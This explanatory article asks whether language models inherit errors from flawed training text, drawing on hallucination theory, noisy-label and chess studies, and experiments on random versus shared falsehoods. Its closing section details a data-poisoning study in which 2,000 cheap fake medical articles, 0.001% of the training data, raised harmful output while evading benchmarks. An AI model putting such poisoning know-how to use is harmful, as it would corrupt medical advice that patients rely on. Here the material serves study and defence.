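# Do AI systems inherit errors from poor training data in fields with weak evidence?

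## What does "garbage in, garbage out" mean for a trained model?

"Garbage in, garbage out" means that a system fed faulty input gives faulty output. Programmers coined the phrase for the computers of the 1950s, and people now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from enormous collections of text. Those collections contain mistakes, one-sided reporting, retracted studies and a lot of junk. Whether these faults reach a model's answers matters most in subjects such as nutrition, psychology and preclinical medicine (laboratory and animal work done before trials in people), where the published research itself may be wrong and readers have few ways to check.

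The idea is older than the phrase. Charles Babbage, who designed a programmable computing machine, recalled in 1864 that people had twice asked him whether it would give the right answers if someone put in the wrong figures. The earliest printed use of the phrase cited in Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022) is from an Indiana newspaper of 10 November 1957. In it, William Mellin, an Army programmer, explained that a sloppily programmed problem gets an incorrect answer, and that the machine cannot correct it because "It can't think for itself." The garbage there was bad programming, but by 1961 a Virginia newspaper was using the phrase for bad data, which is the usual sense today.

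"Garbage in, garbage out" holds almost exactly for a program that applies fixed rules. A payroll program multiplies hours by an hourly rate. If a clerk types 80 hours instead of 8, one employee's pay comes out ten times too high, everyone else's stays right, and an auditor can find the entry that caused the error. Training a language model, by contrast, adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until they fit the whole body of text reasonably well, and each answer depends on very many of them at once. A false sentence in one document may therefore have no effect, because many other documents contradict it. It may also affect answers to questions the document didn't address, because the model has generalised from it.

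*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that ordinary training leads to some false output even when the training text is free of error. For example, no pattern predicts a person's birthday, so a model can only learn the date from text that states it. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. A chatbot's wrong answer is therefore not, by itself, evidence that its source was wrong. A model inherits an error only when a fault in its training data reappears in its answers because it learned from that data.

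### From a web page to an answer

Most companies keep the details of training secret, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes everything about its Olmo models, including the text they learn from. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages of training. By far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The developers then continue with 100 billion tokens of text chosen to strengthen mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and with a further batch of long documents. The task of predicting text does not separate true sentences from false ones, so the model learns to predict both.

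In post-training, the next stage, the model learns from examples of instructions with good responses, then from pairs of better and worse responses, and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass a check, such as reaching the correct solution to a mathematics problem. This stage can remove some of the errors the model learned in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues note that it reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

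Many chatbots can search the web when a user asks something, and the software gives the model the pages it finds along with the question. This process, called retrieval, differs from training because it doesn't change the model's parameters. A false claim from a retrieved page stops reaching the model once the page disappears, while one learned in training stays until the developer trains the model again.

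The nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" shows almost every step by which an error can pass through training data into a model. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two papers from the 1950s that were printed in two columns. When the papers were digitised, "vegetative" in one column was joined to "electron" in the other. Decades later the phrase appeared in Iranian papers, apparently through a translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Snoswell and colleagues then gave several models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, which the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

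GPT-3 could not look anything up, so it must have learned the phrase in training. Snoswell and colleagues compared what outsiders know about the different models' training data and concluded that the most likely source was Common Crawl, a vast public archive of web pages, but OpenAI has not released the data that would prove it. With an open model, a researcher could search the training data directly. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that finds word-for-word matches between an Olmo model's answer and its full training text within seconds. The test also does not show that GPT-3 would have recommended the technique to a biologist, because it used a snippet from the paper that contains the error, which is the kind of prompt most likely to produce the error.

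A made-up disease shows how easily people confuse training with retrieval. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented "bixonimania", an eye condition supposedly caused by too much screen light, and her team posted two blog posts and two fake preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed) about it in early 2024. By April 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as a real and fairly rare condition, and ChatGPT and Google's Gemini repeated the claim. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that the material entered the training data through Common Crawl. That may be right, but a few months is little time to collect pages, train a model on them and release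 it. Copilot was part of the Bing search engine, so it may simply have looked the preprints up.

### Five kinds of bad data

Random error, the most familiar kind, varies from document to document and follows no pattern. For example, one page might give the boiling point of ethanol as 87°C and another as 73°C, while most correctly give about 78°C.

A coherent error is one that many documents share, such as the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains, or one that follows a consistent rule. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) introduced random and coherent errors into separate versions of training text made from Wikipedia paragraphs. In the first version, each name was replaced with a random name of the same type, so "France" might become a different country each time. In the second, every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became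 "Tokyo". The false statements in the second version agree with one another across pages, so a model has no contradiction to learn from.

Selective reporting can mislead readers even when every published sentence is true. Suppose twenty laboratories test whether a herbal supplement improves memory. Three find that it does and publish their results. The other seventeen find no effect and do not publish. All three papers may describe their own data accurately, yet anyone who reads only the published work will conclude that the supplement improves memory. Researchers use the term publication bias for the tendency of studies that find an effect to be published more often than those that do not. Checking documents one at a time cannot catch this bias, because the unpublished results are not there to check.

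Training data can also include fabricated or retracted work. The bixonimania preprints were openly fake. One stated "This entire paper is made up", and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, but other researchers still cited the work. Most fakes are harder to spot. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* counts nearly two dozen articles that use "vegetative electron microscopy" or a close variant, and treats such phrases as a sign of paper mills, businesses that produce fake research for sale. Springer Nature retracted one of the articles in 2024. Elsevier at first defended the wording in another. Retracting a paper does little to correct the training data, because copies stay online and the notice is often on a separate page.

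Finally, a lot of text is trivial without being false. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) takes its examples from Twitter/X, where posts can be very popular and have almost no content. A joke about Mondays makes no claim that a model could get wrong, so any harm from such text must come about in another way, for instance by taking up room. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, cite experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li in which low-quality data cut the amount of knowledge a model could store, sometimes by a factor of twenty. That is real damage, but the model loses facts rather than learning false ones.

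### What a model can inherit

The worry that a chatbot has absorbed the faults of nutrition research could refer to several problems. The simplest is that the model repeats a false claim from its training text. For example, it might say that a food prevents a disease when it does not. A tester can count such errors where the truth is known.

A slanted picture of a field is harder to notice. A model asked about the memory supplement might describe the three published studies accurately but never mention that other laboratories found no effect. Checking each sentence would turn up no errors, but the answer as a whole would mislead because the training text had the same slant.

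A model can also inherit unwarranted confidence. If a paper on forty students concludes flatly that a technique "improves memory", the model may repeat the conclusion as firmly as it would state the boiling point of water. Even if the claim turns out to be true, the study doesn't justify that much confidence. Overconfidence can also come from how models are tested. Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard tests for comparing models mostly award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that sometimes answers "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. A model tuned to do well on such tests could state a nutrition claim with confidence even though its sources had carefully hedged it.

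### What makes a field's evidence weak

A weak-evidence field is one in which many published claims rest on small, biased or unreplicated studies and few are ever decisively tested. Feedback is usually slow or absent when a claim is wrong, and researchers often disagree about what to measure. A field need not have all of these problems. Some nutrition studies, for example, follow a hundred thousand people but still have the other problems.

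The claim that a diet prevents heart disease is much harder to check than arithmetic. Anyone can recalculate 17 × 24 = 408 in a minute, and an engineer who gets it wrong will probably find out. Diet researchers often rely on what people remember eating. People who eat many vegetables also tend to smoke less and exercise more, so it is hard to tell which habit helped. A heart attack may not occur until thirty years later, if at all, and researchers disagree about whether a change in blood cholesterol is an adequate stand-in for it.

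Reinforcement learning works well for arithmetic because a computer can check the answer and reward the right one, whatever the pretraining text contained. The developer has no verified answer to the diet question. Human raters can reward a cautious tone or agreement with official guidelines, but if the guidelines rest on the same weak studies, the model will inherit their flaws through post-training.

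The strength of evidence varies within a field, though, and sometimes within one textbook chapter, so a single label doesn't fit a whole subject. In nutrition, we know that a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy, and large randomised trials have shown that folic acid taken around conception prevents many defects of the brain and spine. The evidence on whether a daily egg is bad for the heart is much weaker. A model might therefore handle one nutrition question well and the next one badly.

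### Two expectations

We might expect models to reproduce the errors in their sources, because they learn to imitate text during pretraining, and a good imitation of wrong text is also wrong. Kalai and colleagues list "garbage in, garbage out" among the causes of error for this reason, and treat the point as too obvious to need a formal proof.

The opposing view is that a large and varied corpus averages out the faults. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) reports that small GPT-2 models (124 million parameters) still predicted clean text well after training on a substantial proportion of incorrect data. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto trained models on samples of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of the smallest sample, the strictest of which kept only 2.1% of the text. Models with at least 330 million parameters,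 if trained for long enough, predicted text better after learning from the unfiltered sample than from any of the filtered ones. Larger models even improved when the researchers added documents whose words had been shuffled into random order. They estimate that doing the same with the whole archive would take about 2,000 times the computation of the largest pretraining runs so far.

*Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) offers a formula that sits between the two expectations:

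L = A/N^α + B/(D^β · Q^γ) + E

L is the model's average error in predicting text, N its number of parameters, D the amount of training text and Q the quality of that text; the other letters are constants. Because D and Q are multiplied together, lower quality has the same effect as having less text, and more text can make up for it in subjects that have text to spare. This is harder in science and medicine, where, according to *Scaling Laws Revisited*, the available text is limited in quantity and uneven in quality.

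All of these results measure how well a model predicts text, not whether its answers are true. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge this. They expect a model trained often enough on the sentence "The capital of France is Copenhagen" to learn the wrong capital, but they argue that such repeated falsehoods are rare on the web. To check, they took questions from a standard exam for models, searched Common Crawl for pages with matching keywords, and had another model, GPT5-mini, judge whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer. On average, they found 2.80 supporting pages and 0.23 refuting ones in medical genetics, and 2.03 and 0.14 in astronomy.

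The check is small, and it covers exam questions with agreed answers. There is no agreed answer about the health effects of eating an egg a day, so pages on the subject can't be sorted by whether they are correct. If publication bias has skewed the studies behind those pages in one direction, a model could average over all of them and still be biased.

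## When do errors in training text cancel out, and when are they learned?

If 101 sources answer the same yes-or-no question and each is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, provided their mistakes are independent. Independent here means that one source's mistake doesn't make the others more likely to be wrong. This follows from the Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows.

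Now suppose that one source ran a study and the other 100 repeated its conclusion. The repetition makes the conclusion look better supported, but all 101 sources are still right only when the study is right, which is 60% of the time.

Most real sources are neither fully independent nor exact copies. Statisticians measure how far their errors go together with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent sources and 1 for copies. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper about letting a language model attempt a mathematics problem several times and vote on the answer, gives a formula for how many independent votes N correlated ones are worth:

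N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.3, our 101 sources are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones. A million sources would barely improve on that, because N_eff can never exceed 1/ρ. The variance of the average vote shrinks toward zero as more independent voters join, but with correlated voters it never falls below p(1 − p)ρ, where p is each voter's chance of being right, according to *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026). If three independent sources are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 65% of the time, not much better than a single source.

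Sources that look separate can share many of their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models acting as judges was worth about 2.2 independent votes and did not do meaningfully better than its best single member. Better models don't solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, accurate models were more likely than weak ones to choose the same wrong answer.

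The majority of a large number of sources can also be reliably wrong. If each of the 101 independent sources is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. But when a question has many possible answers, the correct one can be the most common even if most sources are wrong. Suppose 101 web pages give a person's birthday, and 20 have the correct date while the other 81 each give a different wrong one. The correct date is still by far the most common. Wrong answers to a yes-or-no question can't be spread out this way, because everyone who is wrong gives the same answer.

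### From counting sources to answering questions

A language model can produce an answer by something close to a vote, though it doesn't count sources. The model computes a probability for each possible next word, and the software picks one according to a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, the software draws words in proportion to their probabilities, so an answer with a probability of 60% comes up about six times in ten. Near temperature 0, it almost always picks the most probable word.

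Suppose each source in a model's training text is right 60% of the time, and the model has learned exactly how often each answer to a yes-or-no question appears. With 101 independent sources on each question, the model at temperature 1 gives each answer as often as the sources do, so it is right 60% of the time. At temperature 0 it always gives the most common answer, so it is right about 98% of the time. If the sources on each question all copy a single study, the model is right 60% of the time at either temperature.

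This calculation assumes that the model matches the frequencies in its text and gives true statements no extra probability. The way pretraining scores predictions gives some reason to expect this. For each word of the training text, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word. Suppose that 60 of 100 pages complete a sentence with the right answer and 40 complete it with the same wrong one. A model that assigns 60% to the right answer and 40% to the wrong one has an average penalty of 0.67. A model that assigns 99% to the right answer and 1% to the wrong one has a penalty near zero on the 60 pages but a large one on the other 40, and its average is 1.85. Matching the text gives the lowest possible average penalty, unless something else on the page, such as its style or source, indicates which answer is coming. The arithmetic would be the same if the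 wrong answer were on the 60 pages and the right one on the 40.

In this behaviour, called frequency matching, a model gives each answer the probability with which it appears in the training text, whether or not it is true. These probabilities are a poor guide to how likely a claim is to be true. If "yes" and "no" seemed equally likely beforehand, and 61 of our 101 independent sources answer "yes", the chance that "yes" is right is above 99.9%, but a frequency-matching model gives it about 60%. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes this point, and adds that the wisdom of the crowd applies only in some domains. Copying has the opposite effect and makes the model overconfident. When all 101 sources repeat one study, the model learns to be almost certain of a claim that has a 60% chance of being right.

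### A theory that starts from clean text

Kalai and colleagues build their theory of hallucination (a model's production of plausible falsehoods) on this same tendency to match the text. They study the base model, which is the model as it stands after pretraining and before any post-training, and prove a lower limit on how often it produces errors:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false. The term err_iiv is the share of statements misclassified when the model's own probabilities are used to sort an equal mix of valid statements and errors. |V|/|E| is the number of possible valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, which is tiny for birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text.

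The limit matters because δ should be close to zero after pretraining. If multiplying all of the model's higher probabilities by some factor would lower its average penalty, further training would make that adjustment. So a well-trained base model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will produce false ones. It could avoid this by always answering "I don't know", but then it would no longer match the training text.

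The proof assumes that the training text has no errors and that, for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the correct answers are independent of one another. It therefore doesn't cover whether mistakes in the text are independent or shared. Kalai and colleagues expect the errors and half-truths in real text to push the error rate above the proof's lower limit. Their evidence for "garbage in, garbage out" includes TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

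Kalai and colleagues describe a small δ as a form of calibration, which normally means that claims given a 70% probability are true 70% of the time. Matching the training text also means matching the truth if the text is free of errors. But if the text contains falsehoods, a base model that matched it perfectly would repeat each one as often as people had written it.

### Learning from labels that are mostly wrong

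Before large language models existed, researchers found that neural networks can learn from data in which most of the answers are wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise images, including handwritten digits. For every correctly labelled digit, they added 100 copies of it with random labels. A picture of a 7 therefore had the label "7" about 11 times in 101, and each of the nine wrong labels about 10 times. The best network still recognised 91% of new digits.

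The network could do this because the random labels were spread across the digits and roughly cancelled out, leaving a small surplus of correct labels to learn from. Rolnick and colleagues then biased the wrong labels towards particular digits, using 20 noisy labels for each clean one. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the right one.

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) later proved that certain networks, given enough data, can approach the best possible accuracy despite evenly spread errors, as long as the share of wrong labels stays below a limit. With K possible labels, that limit is (K − 1)/K. It is 50% for a yes-or-no question and 90% for ten digits, so the experiment with 90 wrong labels in 101 was just within it.

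A network also needs more correct data to tolerate a higher proportion of errors. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, it needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten noisy labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. There may be enough correct text on a popular subject but not on an obscure one, even if the errors are completely random.

The independence assumption is quite strong. Rolnick and colleagues let the wrong label depend on which digit the picture showed, but never on the individual picture, and they excluded deliberate deception. A 7 that looked like a 1 was therefore no more likely than any other 7 to be labeled "1". Errors in training text often do depend on the individual case, because a finding that looks convincing for a bad reason will mislead many people at once.

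Random noise in a language model's pretraining text also does surprisingly little damage to its predictions. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* trained GPT-2 models on web text with random tokens mixed in. When noise made up 20% of the data, loss on clean text rose by only about 1%, although noise could still reduce accuracy on later tasks. The paper's proof assumes that gibberish and real text never begin the same way, so the model can learn about each without confusing them. But a false sentence about eggs begins much like a true one, and the model has to divide probability between the two, so tolerance of gibberish is weak evidence of tolerance of falsehood.

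### Models that outperform the people they imitate

A model that favours the most common answer should sometimes do better than any of the people whose work it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transcendence* using chess, where ratings measure skill. They trained 50-million-parameter models on games from the website Lichess, giving them the moves and results but not the players' ratings or the rules. One model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, another from those rated up to 1300 and a third from those rated up to 1500.

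At a temperature close to zero, the chess models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their idealised setting, a model cannot beat the best player in its training group at temperature 1, because it draws its moves from the average of the players' habits. Lowering the temperature works like a majority vote. If weak players usually find a decent move but blunder in different ways, the decent move is the most common, and the model drops the blunders. The model trained on players rated up to 1000 chose the best move, as judged by the chess program Stockfish, 22.6% of the time at temperature 1 and 29.6% near zero.

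The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not rise above 1500. Zhang and colleagues think its players' errors were too similar to cancel out. A 1000-rated player may play like a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but a 1500-rated player probably differs from a 2000-rated player in more than random slips, because he and his equals lack ideas that the 2000-rated player has. In positions that came up often, the stronger players' moves did vary less. This supports the explanation, but the evidence comes mostly from openings and endgames, because most middlegame positions occur only once.

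Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied facts instead of chess. They generated text about fictional people and places from simulated experts. In one experiment, each expert knew only a fifth of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest, chosen separately for each expert. A GPT-2 model trained on text from 100 such experts completed more than 80% of the facts correctly at temperature 0, but only about 20% at temperature 1. As in the birthday example above, the right answer is usually the most common one, because about 20 of the 100 experts give it and the other 80 give a variety of wrong answers.

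Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that errors are rarely this independent, because people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions about it. They propose that a model can still do well if people write mainly about what they know. For example, a lawyer who comments often on contracts and seldom on cryptography adds more accurate text than inaccurate text. In a second experiment, each simulated expert knew as little as 1% of the facts but tended to write about those. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and their tendency to write about what they knew was strong enough.

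Errors in training text cancel out only if some of the writers know the answer. Lawyers know contract law, for example. But if nobody has settled whether eating an egg a day harms the heart, nutrition researchers may share the same mistake even if they write most of the text on the subject.

### One right solution and one wrong one

Krestnikov's experiments directly compare scattered and shared falsehoods. In the main version, Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so frequency doesn't indicate which solution is right.

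In the random-error corpus, each wrong solution contains a slip that follows no pattern, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the coherent corpus, all wrong solutions to problems of one type apply the same false rule. One such rule is to multiply only the first term in a bracket, so 3(2x + 5) always becomes 6x + 5.

Krestnikov then measured how much probability the trained model gave to the correct solution, compared with every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have written:

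share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution)]

A model that gives correct solutions only as often as they appear in its training data scores 50%, because half of those solutions were correct. If training itself makes correct solutions more likely, the score should be higher.

At 86 million parameters, the model gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability when errors were random. The figure was 59.4% with a second corpus, in which each problem appears only once, with either a right or a wrong solution. Correct solutions therefore have a real but modest advantage at this size, since training moved only about nine percentage points of probability from the wrong solutions to the right one.

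The model showed no such preference against a single coherent false rule. The correct share was 50.1% on the second corpus and between 43.5% and 48.8% on the main corpus for models of various sizes. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall on the main corpus to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter, since shorter strings of text are more probable. The false rule did about as well as the true one because both predict the text equally well within this corpus.

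### When the model can predict the mistake

A random slip differs from a coherent rule in more than one way, so Krestnikov ran a further test that changed only how the wrong answers were chosen. The program produced wrong answers to multiplication problems by adding one of ten fixed offsets to the correct answer. In one corpus, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the offset. For instance, the answer might always be 4 too high when that number ends in 3, and 9 too high when it ends in 7. A model can learn such a pattern. With 474 million parameters, the correct answer's share fell to 43.4%, well below the 50% that frequency matching would give.

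When the choice depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was about 49%. When it depended on all the numbers in a way the models never learned, the share was 54.8%, almost the same as for random errors. The correct answer's share fell as the wrong answer became easier to predict.

The correct answer still held 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the false pattern selects, so the models had not come to prefer the false answer. The correct answer's lower overall share may also reflect weaker arithmetic, because the corpora contained different problems and a model that is unsure of the right answer spreads its probability more widely. Krestnikov concludes that this explanation cannot be distinguished from a shift towards the false pattern using the saved results.

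The differences persisted in larger models, which Krestnikov tested on problems that they had not seen in training:

| Parameters | Random errors | One false rule | Learnable choice of wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 418 million | 56.8% | 50.2% | 44.7% |
| 474 million | 54.9% | 49.9% | 43.4% |
| 1.12 billion | 55.5% | 49.5% | 43.8% |
| 2.16 billion | 54.5% | 50.7% | 43.1% |
| 3.08 billion | 56.6% | 49.3% | 43.7% |

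Models of the same sizes trained only on correct solutions scored above 96%, so the measure works well here. Increasing model size sevenfold did not make the models noticeably better at rejecting either kind of falsehood.

Krestnikov also varied the proportion of errors. With four different random errors for each correct solution, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 36.1% of the probability, although it made up only 20% of the solutions. Scattered errors can thus have less influence than their share of the training text.

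Models favored a coherent rule more when most of the training solutions followed it. The smallest model, with 3.5 million parameters, preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. These are percentages of pairs, not probabilities of a false answer. A model that matched the training frequencies exactly would give the false solution a probability of 60% in the 60% corpus, and would therefore prefer it in every pair.

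### Why pairwise tests exaggerate

The usual test of whether a model favors the truth compares the probabilities it assigns to one true and one false completion. This is fair when there is only one false answer, as with Krestnikov's coherent rule, but misleading when the errors are spread across many false answers.

Suppose a model assigns the correct solution a probability of 50%, exactly its frequency in the training text, and divides the other 50% equally among ten wrong solutions. Each wrong solution then has a probability of 5%. The correct solution is ten times as likely as any wrong one, even though the model gives it no extra probability for being correct.

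The effect was large in Krestnikov's experiments. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution beat a single wrong one in 87.4% of pairs and held, on average, 77.6% of their combined probability. Its share against all possible wrong solutions was only 59.0%. In the smallest model, on the corpus where each problem appears once, the correct solution won 76.3% of pairs, but its share against all possible wrong solutions was 50.2%, which is no preference.

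A chatbot's user may still benefit from this splitting of errors. Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models write out solutions, taking the most probable text at each step. Models that had learned from random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, while those that had learned from a coherent rule solved 35.5%. When many different wrong answers split the probability, the right answer can come first even if training has given it no extra probability. The majority of our 101 sources is accurate for the same reason.

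### What the author withdrew

Krestnikov began with a theory about compression. A good predictor of text is also a good compressor, because it needs to store only what it fails to predict. The rules of algebra are short and cover every correct solution, but a compressor has to store random errors one by one. On this view, a model should favour the truth because the truth is simpler, and should favour it more strongly as the false alternative becomes more complicated.

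The first version of the paper reported such a pattern. When Krestnikov randomly assigned one of several false rules to each problem, the correct solution won 79.1% of pairwise comparisons with two rules and 90.1% with ten. However, its share when measured against all the wrong solutions fell from 47.8% to 38.7%. Adding rules split the wrong answers in more ways, which raised the pairwise score without increasing the preference for truth. In a second experiment, lengthening a false system by adding constants also did not raise the correct solution's share against all the wrong solutions.

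Krestnikov has therefore withdrawn the claim that the preference depends on how complicated the false system is. He has also withdrawn the claims that the preference appears in models of every size and that models trained on coherent errors prefer the correct answer less often than chance. The length of the solutions caused that last result. The title still calls truth a "compression artifact", but he now describes compression as an interpretation that his experiments do not measure.

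### How far the results reach

*Truth as a Compression Artifact* is a preprint by a single author, and nobody else appears to have repeated its main experiments. Its largest model is small by today's standards. The runs with models above a billion parameters made less than half a pass through the training text, with only two repetitions per condition.

The finding about random errors is the less secure of the two main results. On the main corpus, models below 86 million parameters showed no preference for correct solutions, although on the second corpus the preference appeared from 12 million. The measure is also unreliable for the smallest models. Models with 3.5 million parameters that had seen only correct solutions averaged 64.1%, when they should have scored about 100%. A 413-million-parameter model of a different design scored barely above 50% against random errors, so the preference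 may depend partly on the design.

The result for coherent errors is more consistent, with one exception. In the experiment on complexity, models somewhat favored the truth over a single false rule that was constructed differently, and Krestnikov cannot explain why. The altered Wikipedia text gives some support outside mathematics. When every "France" was changed to "Japan", models preferred the true paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs. The corresponding test with random names cannot be interpreted, because nobody can list all the false paragraphs that might have appeared, and comparing single pairs has the flaw described above.

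These models were also trained only on the experiment's data. A commercial chatbot's training data contains textbooks, worked examples and people correcting each other, so it includes more that contradicts a false rule about brackets. Krestnikov tested a small version of this by adding tasks that checked the false rule's results against other mathematics. The smallest models then preferred the correct solution in 70.9% of pairs, up from 47.2%. He did not measure the full share, so it isn't clear how much of the increase is real. If it is real, a shared error should be hardest to correct where the training data contains little else related to it.

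### Which errors should survive

Krestnikov's results, together with the work on noisy labels and chess, suggest that scattered mistakes should cancel out in larger models, as long as the correct answer is still the most common one and the model favours common answers. Wrong figures for the boiling point of ethanol, for example, should do little harm, because they disagree with each other and most pages give the right one. Larger models should still learn mistakes that many sources share, such as a claim that a hundred papers take from one faulty study. Those papers contain nothing to correct the claim, and each further paper that repeats it should make the model more confident in it.

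## How much false or low-quality text does it take to harm a model?

A hundred papers that repeat one faulty study would total about a million tokens if each had 10,000. Olmo 3's pretraining text has up to 5.9 trillion tokens, so the papers would make up roughly one part in six million of it. They could still affect the model's answers about the study, because those answers depend mainly on text about that topic, and nearly all of the other text is about something else.

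Suppose a corpus has 100 billion tokens, and someone replaces 1 million of them (0.001%) with false articles about the side effects of one drug. If the corpus also has 1 billion tokens of accurate text about those side effects, the false articles make up only 0.1% of the text on the subject. If it has 2 million accurate tokens, they make up a third. If the drug is obscure and the corpus has only 500,000 accurate tokens, two-thirds of the text on its side effects is false, and a model that tends to give the most common answer will probably get them wrong.

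Real corpora cover medical topics very unevenly. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, studied The Pile, a public training corpus of web pages, books and scientific papers. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, the 60 medical topics they chose come up more than 14 million times, in about 4.5% of The Pile's documents. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most frequent, and the names of specific medications are among the rarest.

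### Planted medical misinformation

Alber and colleagues simulated what would happen if someone posted medical misinformation online and a developer then collected it as training text. They replaced small parts of The Pile with fake medical articles generated with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, reports that they produced 150,000 articles within 24 hours. The articles contradicted accepted medicine in various ways, for example by playing down the risks of a procedure.

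According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, the first seven models had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 31.4 billion tokens each. One trained only on unaltered text. For the other six, fake articles about general medicine, neurosurgery or medications made up 0.5% or 1% of all training tokens. (TechSpot describes these figures as shares of the text on each topic, which would mean much less fake text.) The researchers then had the models continue short openings that named a medical concept, and read hundreds of the resulting passages for harmful content.

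The models trained on fake articles produced more harmful content about the subjects of those articles. TechSpot reports that they also produced more harmful content about medical subjects the articles did not cover.

Alber and colleagues then tested smaller shares of false text in the training data. The smallest share with a statistically significant harmful effect was 0.001%, in a model with 4 billion parameters and about 105 billion training tokens. Reaching that share took 2,000 fake articles about vaccines, which cost $5 to generate.

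At that dose, harmful content increased by "4.8 percent", according to Tangermann's quotation from the paper. This probably means 4.8 percentage points, or about one more harmful passage in every 21, rather than 4.8% of the original rate. TechSpot reports that just over 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. If that is right, an increase of 4.8% of the original rate would be only about a third of a percentage point, and the researchers would have had to read tens of thousands of passages to detect it.

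Standard tests did not reveal the damage. The corrupted models did about as well as the clean ones on five medical benchmarks, which consist mostly of multiple-choice questions from medical exams. One of these, MedMCQA, covers over 2,000 healthcare topics, so few of its questions can have been about the subjects of the planted text. Models this small may also score too low on exam questions for the damage to lower their scores much. A developer who relied on such tests could just as easily miss an accidental error about one drug.

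Alber and colleagues tried three ways to repair the models after training, and none significantly reduced harmful content. They told the 0.001% model to follow the best available evidence, and in a separate test gave it relevant abstracts from PubMed, the main database of medical research. They also further trained a model with a dose of 0.1% on about 16,000 medical questions and answers. But these were weak tests, because the models had not been through the post-training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions, and the PubMed test used only nine different abstracts.

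Checking the model's output worked better. GPT-4 first breaks a passage into simple claims that link two medical terms, such as "aspirin may treat hemorrhagic stroke". Software then looks for each claim's closest match in a knowledge graph, a database of 416,302 links between 21,706 medical concepts. If the graph has no such link, the software flags the claim as false. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, but about one in five passages it flagged was harmless.

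This check works better for settled medicine than for disputed medicine. An algorithm compiled the graph from papers in PubMed, so the check can pass a false claim that came from a faulty study or reject a true one that is too new to be in the graph. Alber and colleagues class PubMed as hard for outsiders to corrupt because its papers go through peer review. That is reasonable when the threat is planted fakes, but peer review does not keep out small or biased studies, and, as TechSpot points out, PubMed also contains treatments that doctors have since abandoned.

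### A number of documents or a share of the corpus?

Alber and colleagues estimated that the same attack on Llama 2, Meta's model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would require 40,000 fake articles. They had used 2,000 themselves, but Llama 2's training text was about 20 times as large. The estimate assumes that the number of fake articles needed grows in proportion to the training text. If that number is fixed instead, 2,000 articles would be enough for a model of any size.

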